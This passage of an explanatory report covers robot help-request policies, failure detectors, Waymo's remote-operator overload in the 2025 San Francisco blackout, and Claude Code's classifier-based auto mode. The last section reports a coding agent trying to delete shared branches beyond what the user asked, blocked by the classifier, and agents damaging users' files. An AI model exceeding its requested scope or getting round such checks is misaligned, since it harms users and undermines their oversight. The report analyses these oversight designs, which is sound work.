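where *w* sets how much workload matters, and *G* measures the risk that the robot's preferred action is the wrong one. *G* is an optimistic estimate for the second-best action minus a pessimistic estimate for the best. Suppose the robot thinks its best action has a 70 percent chance of success, give or take 15 points, and the next best has 60 percent, give or take 20. Then *G* is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. If *w* is 1, the robot asks when the predicted workload is 0.2. After several recent questions have raised the prediction to 0.3, it tries by itself instead.

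In a test with 19 people, this robot mostly asked about banana slices, which it found hard to pick up, and handled carrot and melon alone. It had a 26 percent higher success rate than a robot that never asked, and workload rose 47 percent less than with a robot that always asked. The participants had no other task during the meal, so the test did not measure how interruptions affect other work.

Jiang and colleagues compared their policy with a LinUCB method from this research but did not include the workload model. Adding a workload model to their policy would account for the burden of interrupting the operator, which its rewards leave out.

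### When to stop trying, and whom to help first

Jiang and colleagues leave teams of robots to future work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a related problem, in which several software agents share one busy person. Each agent lacks a piece of information that it can look for in old records or ask the person to supply. If the records contain the answer with probability *p*, and each search finds an answer that is there with probability *α*, then after *k* failed searches the chance that the next one succeeds is

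*pα*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)*ᵏ*)

The same formula describes a stuck robot if *p* is the chance that it can free itself at all and *α* is the chance that any one attempt works when it can. With invented values of *p* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.5, the first attempt has a 40 percent chance of working. The chance falls to 33 percent after one failure, and to 25, 17 and 10 percent after two, three and four. A limit on failed attempts is therefore sensible as well as predictable.

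With several agents, the best time to ask depends on each agent's other work as well as its own chances. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work can be better off asking early, because the answer may come while it does that work. Similarly, a robot that can map a side tunnel in the meantime might ask sooner than one that can only wait.

They also prove that no ranking calculated separately for each agent is always optimal, because the right question to answer first depends on all the others waiting. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

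In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can keep searching after asking a question and withdraw it if it finds the answer first. A stuck robot could do the same by alerting the operator, continuing its attempts, and cancelling the alert if it gets free. The operator would then not have to help but would still be distracted by the alert, which Wang and colleagues count as a separate burden.

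## Robot failure detectors: setting a threshold from a false-alarm limit

A robot exploring a tunnel can measure how far it has moved and how much new ground it has covered, but a robot arm folding a rope has no comparable measure of progress. A neural network controlling the arm keeps producing movements whether or not the task is going well, and no error code appears when the rope slips. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows simulated arms that miss a tin of soup and stop, or lose their grip on a coffee pot and drift away.

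Engineers run a failure detector alongside the program that controls the robot. The detector scores each moment for signs of failure and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The scores have no natural unit, so a score of 7 can't be interpreted without a threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold from successful runs alone. Engineers then don't have to set it by testing on failures, which can damage the robot and are too varied for anyone to collect an example of every kind.

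### From successful runs to a threshold

The simplest version has four steps:

1. Choose a limit *α*, the largest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm, such as 5 percent.
2. Collect *N* successful runs and record the highest score in each.
3. Sort these *N* peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Set the threshold at the peak in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 19 runs and a 5 percent limit, the threshold's position in the ranking is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold one time in 20. The argument works for any kind of score, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A gripper that wears out between the first run and the last breaks that condition.

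The number of runs determines how low the false-alarm limit can be. With ten runs, it can't go below 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent, because a stricter limit would require an eleventh peak.

The false-alarm limit applies to a whole run, whereas the rates for process-plant detectors apply to each check. A detector with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm on each check would raise at least one in over 99 percent of runs with 100 checks.

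The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of runs engineers might have collected. If none of their 19 peaks falls in the top tenth of possible peaks, the threshold will be too low and the true false-alarm rate will exceed 10 percent. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. With 199 runs, the chance that the true rate exceeds 10 percent is below 1 percent.

### A threshold that varies over a run

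Scores also rise and fall during normal work. They may be low while the arm reaches for an object and high while it grasps, because successful grasps differ from one another. Park and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes with time:

threshold(*t*) = *m*(*t*) + *k* × *s*(*t*)

One group of successful runs supplies the average score *m* and the spread *s* at each moment *t*. Each run in a separate group of successful runs supplies the largest value that (score − *m*) / *s* reaches during that run. The multiplier *k* comes from ranking those largest values, much as in the simple version.

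The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Moment | Average score | Spread | Scores in one successful run | Deviation, in spreads | Threshold if *k* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Grasping | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1.0 | 9 |
| Lifting | 3 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

This run's largest deviation is 1.2. If the largest deviation across 19 such runs is 1.5, a 5 percent limit sets *k* at 1.5. A score of 8 is then normal during a grasp but raises an alarm during a lift. A constant threshold of 9, high enough for the grasp, would miss the problem with the lift.

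The varying threshold assumes that successful runs reach each stage at about the same time. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, point out that a robot may grasp an object only at the second attempt, which delays every later step. The robot could then set off an alarm for being late, even though it has recovered. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses a constant threshold because some of the robot's runs differed too much in length for a varying one.

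### FIPER: two signals that must agree

FIPER, the detector that Römer and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich, looks for unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions.

To detect an unfamiliar scene, FIPER passes the robot's processed camera images to two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second has been trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. The second network is less accurate on unfamiliar scenes, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs as a score for how unfamiliar a scene is.

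To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the robot's control network generate between 30 and 256 alternative plans for its next few movements. It divides the space around the arm into boxes, counts how many plans put the gripper in each box, and calculates the entropy

*E* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of plans in box *i*. If half the plans pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the entropy is 1 bit, however far apart the routes are. If the plans are spread evenly over eight boxes, it is 3 bits. The variance of the plans would be a misleading measure here, because it would be large for a robot that simply has two good routes.

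FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, which filters out isolated odd readings much as an alarm's on-delay does in a process plant. It warns only when both totals exceed their thresholds at the same time. Römer and colleagues argue that robots can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and that even successful runs contain uncertain moments.

Raising an alarm only when both signals exceed their thresholds also keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit. If each signal has a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, so does the pair, because the two can't exceed their thresholds together more often than either one does. If either signal could raise the alarm, as in the *VLA-FAIL* detector, the combined rate could reach 10 percent, and each signal would need a limit of 2.5 percent to keep the combined rate within 5 percent.

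#### Results

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were simulated (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place), and two used real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). In about 70 percent of the 1,540 test runs, the conditions differed from those the robot had learned in, for example because the blocks were a different size.

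The table compares the two ways of combining the signals. The "simple varying" threshold treats each moment separately, so it has no guarantee. The timing figures include only the failures that FIPER detected.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of warning (share of longest allowed run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Guaranteed, varying | 72% | 16% | 47% |
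| Both signals | Guaranteed, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both signals | Simple varying | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal | Guaranteed, varying | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either signal | Guaranteed, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal | Simple varying | 100% | 95% | 2% |

An alarm that either signal can trigger is fast mainly because it goes off in most runs. Römer and colleagues report their main results for the simple varying threshold with both signals. On a task with a 60-second limit, this setup would warn after about 18 seconds, compared with 28 for the guaranteed varying threshold.

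Both settings have an average accuracy of 78 percent when failures and successes count equally. The simple threshold catches 19 more of every 100 failures but also raises false alarms in 19 more of every 100 successful runs. Each additional failure caught therefore comes with one additional false alarm if the robot fails in half its runs, but with 19 if it fails in 5 percent of them.

Thresholds with a guarantee also produced more false alarms than their limits allowed. In tests by Römer and colleagues, 13 to 16 percent of successful runs had a false alarm, averaged over limits from 1 to 10 percent. They attribute this to the altered conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and suggest that using more data, with separate sets for training and calibration, might help. They had only ten successful runs for each real task, too few to guarantee most of those limits even if conditions hadn't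 changed.

Adding up all the scores since the start of the run was sometimes more accurate than FIPER's sliding window but much slower to flag failures, because it detected failed runs mostly by their greater length. A plain time limit could catch many of the same runs.

### Accuracy against speed in two later detectors

Park and colleagues' detector, Hide-and-Seek, learns from both failed and successful runs, without labels for when each failure began. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, so the detector has to learn which moment in a run indicates failure.

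In simulated household tasks with one widely used robot model, Hide-and-Seek's average accuracy was 85 percent on tasks it had trained on and 83 percent on new ones. FIPER's uncertainty score was about 60 percent accurate on both, but Park and colleagues tested it without FIPER's other signal. They also used false-alarm limits of 15 to 25 percent, which are high for a system that alerts a person, and a lower limit delays detection.

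At those limits, Hide-and-Seek's alarms came before the failure began, by an average of 2 to 8 percent of the run's length. The AI model GPT-5.2 had marked the start of each failure from video.

The detector's computing time also matters. Hide-and-Seek needs about a thousandth of a second per step. Park and colleagues also tried asking a general vision-language model whether the robot had failed. This took 2.3 seconds per step and was 71 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for Hide-and-Seek. A robot that updates its movements ten times a second would make 23 more updates before getting the answer.

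*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects failures after they begin. The program learns from successful runs what the camera should show shortly after a given set of movements, and scores how far the actual view differs from that. With a camera on the robot's wrist, it caught 95.6 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5 percent of successful runs. When the researchers trained it four times from different random starting points, it caught an average of 93.4 percent of failures and raised false alarms in an average of 4.7 percent of successful runs.

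On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. Some of that delay probably comes from the scoring method, because each score covers eight camera frames, or about 0.8 seconds on the real robot. A one-second delay may be acceptable for a dropped ring but too long when an instrument is tearing tissue.

Huang and colleagues' detector and FIPER were tested on different robots and tasks, so these figures don't show that Huang and colleagues' detector is better. They also deliberately caused 230 of their 320 test failures, for instance by forcing the gripper open, and sudden failures like that may be easier to detect than gradual ones.

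### Missed failures and changed conditions

The guarantee covers only successful runs, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy any false-alarm limit. A similar guarantee for missed failures would need a representative sample of failures, which these methods were designed to work without. With the constant threshold that carries the false-alarm guarantee, FIPER missed 41 percent of failures.

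A robot can also fail while moving confidently among familiar objects. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) give examples in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, such as picking up the wrong item or doing the steps in the wrong order. FIPER could miss these failures because neither of its signals has to rise, and Rolland and colleagues call FIPER's requirement that both signals agree "brittle". Their own detector tracks the objects' positions relative to one another.

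Unfamiliar scenes may also become a less useful warning sign as robots improve. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, from the group behind FIPER, now argue that an unfamiliar scene alone is not a reliable sign of failure for newer general-purpose robot models. Their detector compares the movements proposed by several versions of the same model and treats disagreement as the warning. It was 8 percentage points more accurate than existing methods.

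The false-alarm guarantee weakens when conditions change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. It lists altered surroundings, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons a threshold may stop meeting its limit. With a 15 percent limit, the detector caught 95 percent of failures and raised false alarms in about 12 percent of normal runs. But the test had only nine failures and seven normal runs, and the false-alarm rate varied widely depending on which normal runs were used to set the threshold.

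One response to these changes is to train and calibrate the detector in advance on deliberately altered runs, as *SAFECAST* (2026) describes. Another is to keep counting false alarms. At a 5 percent limit, a robot that completes 200 successful runs in a day should have false alarms in about ten of them. Chance alone would rarely produce 20, so a day with 20 is a good reason to collect new runs and reset the threshold. This count does not show whether the detector has started to miss failures.

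### From one robot to fifty

The number of alarms matters more to an operator than the percentage. If a robot completes 200 successful runs a day, a 5 percent limit allows up to 10 false alarms a day on average, or 500 across fifty such robots, assuming the software sends at most one alert per run. Checking 500 false alarms at 30 seconds each would take more than four hours.

If all fifty robots work the same eight-hour shift, 500 false alarms means about one a minute. The process-plant target of one alarm every ten minutes would allow 48 in the shift. To meet that target over 10,000 successful runs, engineers would have to set the false-alarm limit at 0.48 percent, or lower if real failures also raised alarms. They would need at least 208 successful runs to set a threshold for a 0.48 percent limit.

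If all fifty robots share a threshold that engineers set from 19 runs, and it happens to be too low, it will be too low for every robot. A single robot's average doesn't show this risk. With a threshold set this way, there is about a one-in-seven chance that the fleet will average more than 1,000 false alarms a day.

Some of these alarms will have been raised for a real problem, because any alarm in a successful run counts as false under the guarantee, even one raised when the robot fumbled an object and then picked it up again. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a dataset that records when a robot returns to normal after going wrong. Designers could use such records to set a delay threshold slightly longer than a typical recovery.

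#### How many false alarms are worth accepting

Instead of picking 5 percent by habit, engineers can calculate a limit from what the alarms achieve. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did this for robots that stop and start again at every alarm. In simplified form, their break-even false-alarm rate is

*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *dS* / *C*

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures detected, *S* the saving from each detection and *C* the loss from each false alarm. Suppose that 5 percent of runs fail, the detector catches 90 percent of them, each catch saves five minutes and each false alarm wastes four. The break-even rate is then 5.9 percent, so a 5 percent limit is just worthwhile. If the robot improves and only 1 percent of its runs fail, the break-even rate drops to 1.1 percent, and the same detector now wastes more time than it saves. A better robot therefore needs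 a stricter limit.

In the simulations, false alarms were acceptable in only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs, even for a detector that caught every failure immediately. The savings were small because a failed run ended at a time limit anyway. Where a failure could break something or hurt someone, *S* would be far larger and more false alarms would be acceptable.

When the alarm goes to a person, *C* has to account for the interruption, and *S* depends on whether the operator can do anything useful. None of these studies measured either. Römer, Park, Huang, Ward and their colleagues tested their detectors on simulated or recorded runs, with no operator responding. Römer and colleagues note that in a warehouse someone would have to check every false warning by hand, but they didn't test how long a check takes or how many checks people would make before they started dismissing the warnings.

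## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: too many requests at once

A fleet can send alerts at a much higher rate during an emergency than it does on average. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But the cars sometimes sent a request to a remote operator to confirm that it was safe to go. By early evening, these requests were arriving faster than the operators could answer them, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

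### How a car asks for help

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that nobody watches its cars continuously. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. A free operator certified for that type of question receives the request and sends advice. The software decides whether to use the advice, and the operator returns to a shared pool. Tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle.

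Waymo's operators do not drive the cars. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla's operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The report also describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an operator gave it incorrect information, so an operator's answer does not always prevent a mistake.

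While a car waits for an operator to answer a request, its software stays in control of the driving and, according to Waymo's letter, resolves the vast majority of requests before the operator answers. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) states that cars that ask for confirmation at a dark signal, however, wait until an operator responds. This takes a few seconds on a normal day, but when requests are queued it can hold a car at a junction for as long as the queue lasts.

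Waymo had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one operator for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The fleet made 400,000 trips a week, or about 34 an hour per operator. If each answer took 30 seconds (an invented figure), the operators could keep up with about three and a half requests per trip.

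Outsiders can't tell how close Waymo comes to that limit. In its letter, Waymo gives the average response time only as "a matter of seconds" and withholds the request rate as a trade secret. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

### 20 December 2025

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

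| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3:00 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
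| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | Reports of problem cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. These stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. More than 96 percent of them ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

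Waymo's blog post from that week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, that would be only about one long stop for every four crossings. A fleet can therefore handle most junctions correctly and still block streets.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, and one of those vehicles was 41 minutes late.

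The hotline was meant to let emergency crews get a car moved quickly, but the blackout overloaded it too. Dispatchers made 31 calls and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. An earlier warning came in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes produced no effective response.

### Where the accounts differ

Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals before about 5 pm, but the city's records show a car in the way at 2:20 pm and hotline calls from about 3 pm. Both could be correct, because the earlier cars may have stopped for other reasons. Waymo's filing lists two cars that first responders moved by hand, while the city counts at least four incidents.

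The city also received more reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended rides than at any other time. Refusing new passengers does not take cars off the street, and a car driving back to its depot would have encountered the same dark traffic signals.

In their accounts of a city hearing on 2 March 2026, both SFCTA, the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) say that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure is wrong, since only 829 cars were in the area, and it appears to count stops as cars.

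The most important missing figure is how long the stops lasted. A Waymo representative told regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company first claimed its data on stops were confidential, then released the totals. At the March hearing it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The city can't provide this figure either, because its staff were too busy to log every case and its records don't separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage.

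### Why one cause overwhelmed the operators

Waymo says in its blog post that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked well in smaller outages. A small fleet sends few requests even in a blackout, but when hundreds of cars are in the affected area, the same rule is safe only if they send their requests at different times.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 cars each send an average of one request an hour, independently of one another. That makes about 13 requests a minute. Twenty operators who take 30 seconds per answer can handle 40 a minute, and that many would almost never arrive by chance. If a blackout then makes every car ask after five minutes of driving, the rate rises to 160 a minute.

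This risk can be harder to see as a fleet grows. If each car independently sends an average of one request an hour, 50 cars will send 50, give or take about 7, and 800 cars will send 800, give or take about 28. The variation falls from 14 percent of the average to under 4 percent, so a larger fleet seems to need fewer spare operators per car. In its letter, Waymo says it plans staffing from request rates by city, time of day and expected mileage. Those forecasts suit ordinary days but won't predict a surge in requests caused by a substation fire.

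Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the staffing, but the cars kept waiting because their software correctly followed a rule that was wrong for a blackout.

At the hearing, one city supervisor objected to Waymo's reliance on operators in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference that day. Its figures support this on speed. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel between a car and a US centre and 0.25 seconds between a car and a centre abroad, while cars at junctions were waiting for minutes.

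### An illustrative queue

In the blackout example, 20 operators clear 40 requests a minute. With 800 cars taking turns, each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes (800 / 40). It drives for five of those minutes and is stopped for the other 15, so at any moment three quarters of the fleet, or 600 cars, are stopped.

The queue also forms quickly. If cars meet dark signals at random, about 380 of the 800 will have stopped within five minutes and about 520 within ten. Waymo told the hearing that it can add operators as demand rises, but people called in from a break or from home would arrive after most of the cars had stopped.

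Twenty operators can keep 200 cars driving while they answer requests from another 20. Every car beyond 220 lengthens the queue. Taking 580 cars off the road would therefore leave as many cars moving as before and remove almost all the stationary ones. This is a strong argument for withdrawing cars early, although they need somewhere to park and a way to get there without sending more requests.

Real queues can be worse than the one in this example. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, and speculates that poor handling of requests could make delays spiral. For instance, an operator may clear a car to proceed while the car in front is still waiting for an answer. By the time the road is free, the answer may be out of date, and the car has to request help again. If a quarter of the answers were wasted this way, each car's cycle would lengthen to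 almost 27 minutes and about 650 cars would be standing still.

The table shows how different changes would affect the example.

| Change | Cars standing still, out of 800 |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| 40 operators instead of 20 | 400 |
| Cars proceed alone after one minute without an answer | At most 133 |
| Cars ask at only one dark signal in five | About 16, plus any short queues |

Doubling the staff helps less than changing the cars' behaviour. The company would need at least 73 operators to keep up with every request of this one type in one city.

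### Remedies

#### One answer for many cars

Hundreds of cars sent requests about the same power cut. Waymo's filing describes a new system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they send fewer requests. This works like grouping related alarms in a process plant, except that the single message goes to the machines as well as the operator.

A shared answer also spreads any mistake to every car that uses it. Power may return to one street before the next, and a police officer may be directing traffic at a junction that the software treats as a four-way stop. So each car still has to check what is in front of it, and the regional mark should expire unless someone renews it. Reading an officer's gestures is a known weakness for Waymo's cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of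 its cars in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

#### Detecting the surge early

Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Such an alert can be fast and raise few false alarms. Suppose operators normally receive two of these requests every ten minutes, at random, and the alert goes off when ten arrive within ten minutes. It would go off by chance about once in five months. A blackout that produced 160 requests a minute would trigger it within four seconds.

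By then, the queue would already be forming. Waymo's cars detected dark signals about five hours before the surge, and the company's buildings lost power about two hours before it. An alert based on the number of dark signals could have given staff time to mark the region or bring cars in before the requests piled up.

#### What to do when nobody answers

A car that sends a request to its operators needs a time limit for the answer and a safe action to take when the limit expires. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if a truck's request got no response, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter describes cars pulling over when they lose their connection to the operators. In the blackout, the connection apparently worked but the answers were late, so a fallback triggered only by a lost connection would not have started.

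Smith argues that this affects how a vehicle should be classified. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 4 system must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 system can depend on a person to take over. Smith suggests that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

The right fallback depends on why the car requested help. At a dark signal, Waymo's cars already had a reasonable default of treating the junction as a four-way stop. Waiting five seconds for an operator to confirm this is worthwhile if it might catch a mistake, but after several minutes the certain harm of a blocked junction can outweigh the small chance that the operator would have said no. A car that can't determine whether a road is flooded has no such default and should park. If hundreds of cars try to park at once, however, there may not be enough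 safe places.

The company can also reduce the number of cars that might request help. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service, adds staff or moves requests to another centre.

#### Ranking the requests

Waymo has introduced what SFCTA calls a triage-type system for prioritising operational issues. Ranking can ensure that the most urgent requests wait least, though it does not shorten the queue. In the example, if one request in twenty were urgent and operators always took those first, the cars that sent them would be moving again in about half a minute. The others would wait about 45 seconds longer than their usual 15 minutes.

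It is hard to tell which car is urgent, because a car blocking an ambulance may send the same request as one on an empty street. Software could raise the priority of cars near a siren, a bus route or an emergency scene. It should also account for which cars are blocking others, since answering the car at the front of a line may free five cars, while answering one at the back frees none. Wang and colleagues proved that when software agents share one person, scoring each request separately cannot always give the best order.

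### After the changes

Waymo told the March hearing that it had updated the cars' handling of dark signals, revised its response to outages and improved its staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many staff it had added. The fire and emergency departments had recommended that Waymo connect its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, but the company would not commit to doing so. From July 2026, a state law requires companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

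There appears to be no public test of the dark-signal changes in a comparable blackout. Later disruptions had other causes. KQED reported that Waymo cars were part of a traffic breakdown in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, which prompted a letter from the mayor. In November, Waymo paused service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither event shows whether the changes work, but the flood shows that dark signals are only one of the causes that can stop many cars at once.

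### Choosing which operator should help

Waymo matches each request to an operator certified to handle it. This ensures that the operator knows the task, but if a surge consists of a single type of question, only operators certified for that type can help.

A more flexible method comes from Genua, Boguslavskii and Li (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation*. For each robot failure, their software gives every operator a score:

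score = *A* × (*R* − *C*)

*A* measures how well the operator's estimated abilities match the job. *R* rises with the urgency of the failure and the operator's past speed. *C* is the operator's share of the total time spent on failures so far, and a higher share lowers the score. The operator with the highest score gets the job, and the result is used to update the estimate of their abilities.

When a failure is not urgent, the formula can choose the less suited operator. Suppose *R* is 0.3 and *C* is 0.5 for two operators. An operator with an *A* of 1 scores −0.2, while one with an *A* of 0.5 scores −0.1 and gets the job. Subtracting the workload after multiplying by ability would avoid this.

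Genua and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in pairs. In each pair, one person worked remotely through a screen and the other wore an augmented-reality headset in the room with the robot. Both solved Sudoku puzzles while the robot collected medicines from shelves and ran into staged failures.

| Measure | Random allocation | Adaptive allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete the robot's task | 633 s | 572 s |
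| Total duration of failures | 313 s | 258 s |
| Failures resolved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| Gap between the two operators' time spent on failures | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

Random allocation is a weak baseline. The person in the room resolved nearly every failure in time under both methods, while the remote operator resolved 41 percent in time with random allocation and 55 percent with the adaptive method. A simple rule that sent urgent failures to the person in the room might have done as well as the adaptive method.

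The study also used only one robot, so it did not test what happens when many robots need help at once. Matching each request to the best person saves time when someone is free, but in a surge everyone is busy, and the main decision is which requests to leave waiting.

One option is to reserve a few operators for emergencies. If two of the 20 in the earlier example answered only calls from ambulance and fire crews, the other 18 would clear 36 requests a minute, and about 620 cars would stand still instead of 600. Having someone free to move a car blocking an ambulance is worth that small increase.

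## Claude Code: from approval prompts to automatic checks

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, have long stopped to confirm decisions they could usually make alone, as Waymo's cars did. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The agent waited while the developer read each request and approved or rejected it. A request to run a test might be followed by one to delete a folder.

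Anthropic released an alternative called auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the product's documentation, describes the order in which the software checks an action, with some exceptions:

1. If the action matches one of the developer's own rules, the rule decides whether to allow it, block it or ask.
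2. If the action only reads files, or edits files in the project folder, it goes ahead.
3. Otherwise, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether to allow or block the action.

The classifier looks for actions that go beyond what the user requested. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case where a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project's code), and it tried to delete them from the shared server. The classifier would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. After a block, Claude Code receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so most blocks don't interrupt the user.

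### When the developer is asked again

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the developer gets a prompt. Approving the action restarts auto mode. Users can't change either limit.

The limit of three consecutive blocks works like the on-delay of a process plant alarm, but it counts blocked actions instead of seconds. Waiting for the third block is fairly safe because the classifier has stopped all three actions, so the delay only wastes the agent's time. The limit of twenty catches an agent that mixes blocked actions with harmless ones and so never has three blocks in a row.

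Random mistakes by the classifier would rarely trigger either limit. When Anthropic tested the first version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. If such mistakes were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 16 million harmless actions, and it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty in total.

Mistaken blocks come in clusters. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. If an agent tries to save its results to a company server that the classifier doesn't recognise, every attempt will fail until a person explains whose server it is, so asking after three blocks makes sense.

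The agent may have nobody to ask during an unattended run. The first version stopped such a run when it reached a limit. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the developer may not learn about the problem until later.

### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that many users had stopped reading the prompts and were approving commands by reflex. As evidence, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Anthropic accepts, however, that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

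That last point weakens the argument. If three commands in a hundred should be rejected, a perfect reviewer also approves 97 percent. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, the classifier blocked something in only about 10 percent of sessions. In the other 90 percent, approving everything would have produced the same result as the classifier.

Plans are also a poor comparison. A user who rejects a plan can tell the agent what to change, so many rejections may be ordinary revisions. A plan also gives the reviewer more information than a command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks abstract plans among the most informative things a user can review, and raw one-line commands among the least.

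Even a rested and careful developer can approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid the prompts.

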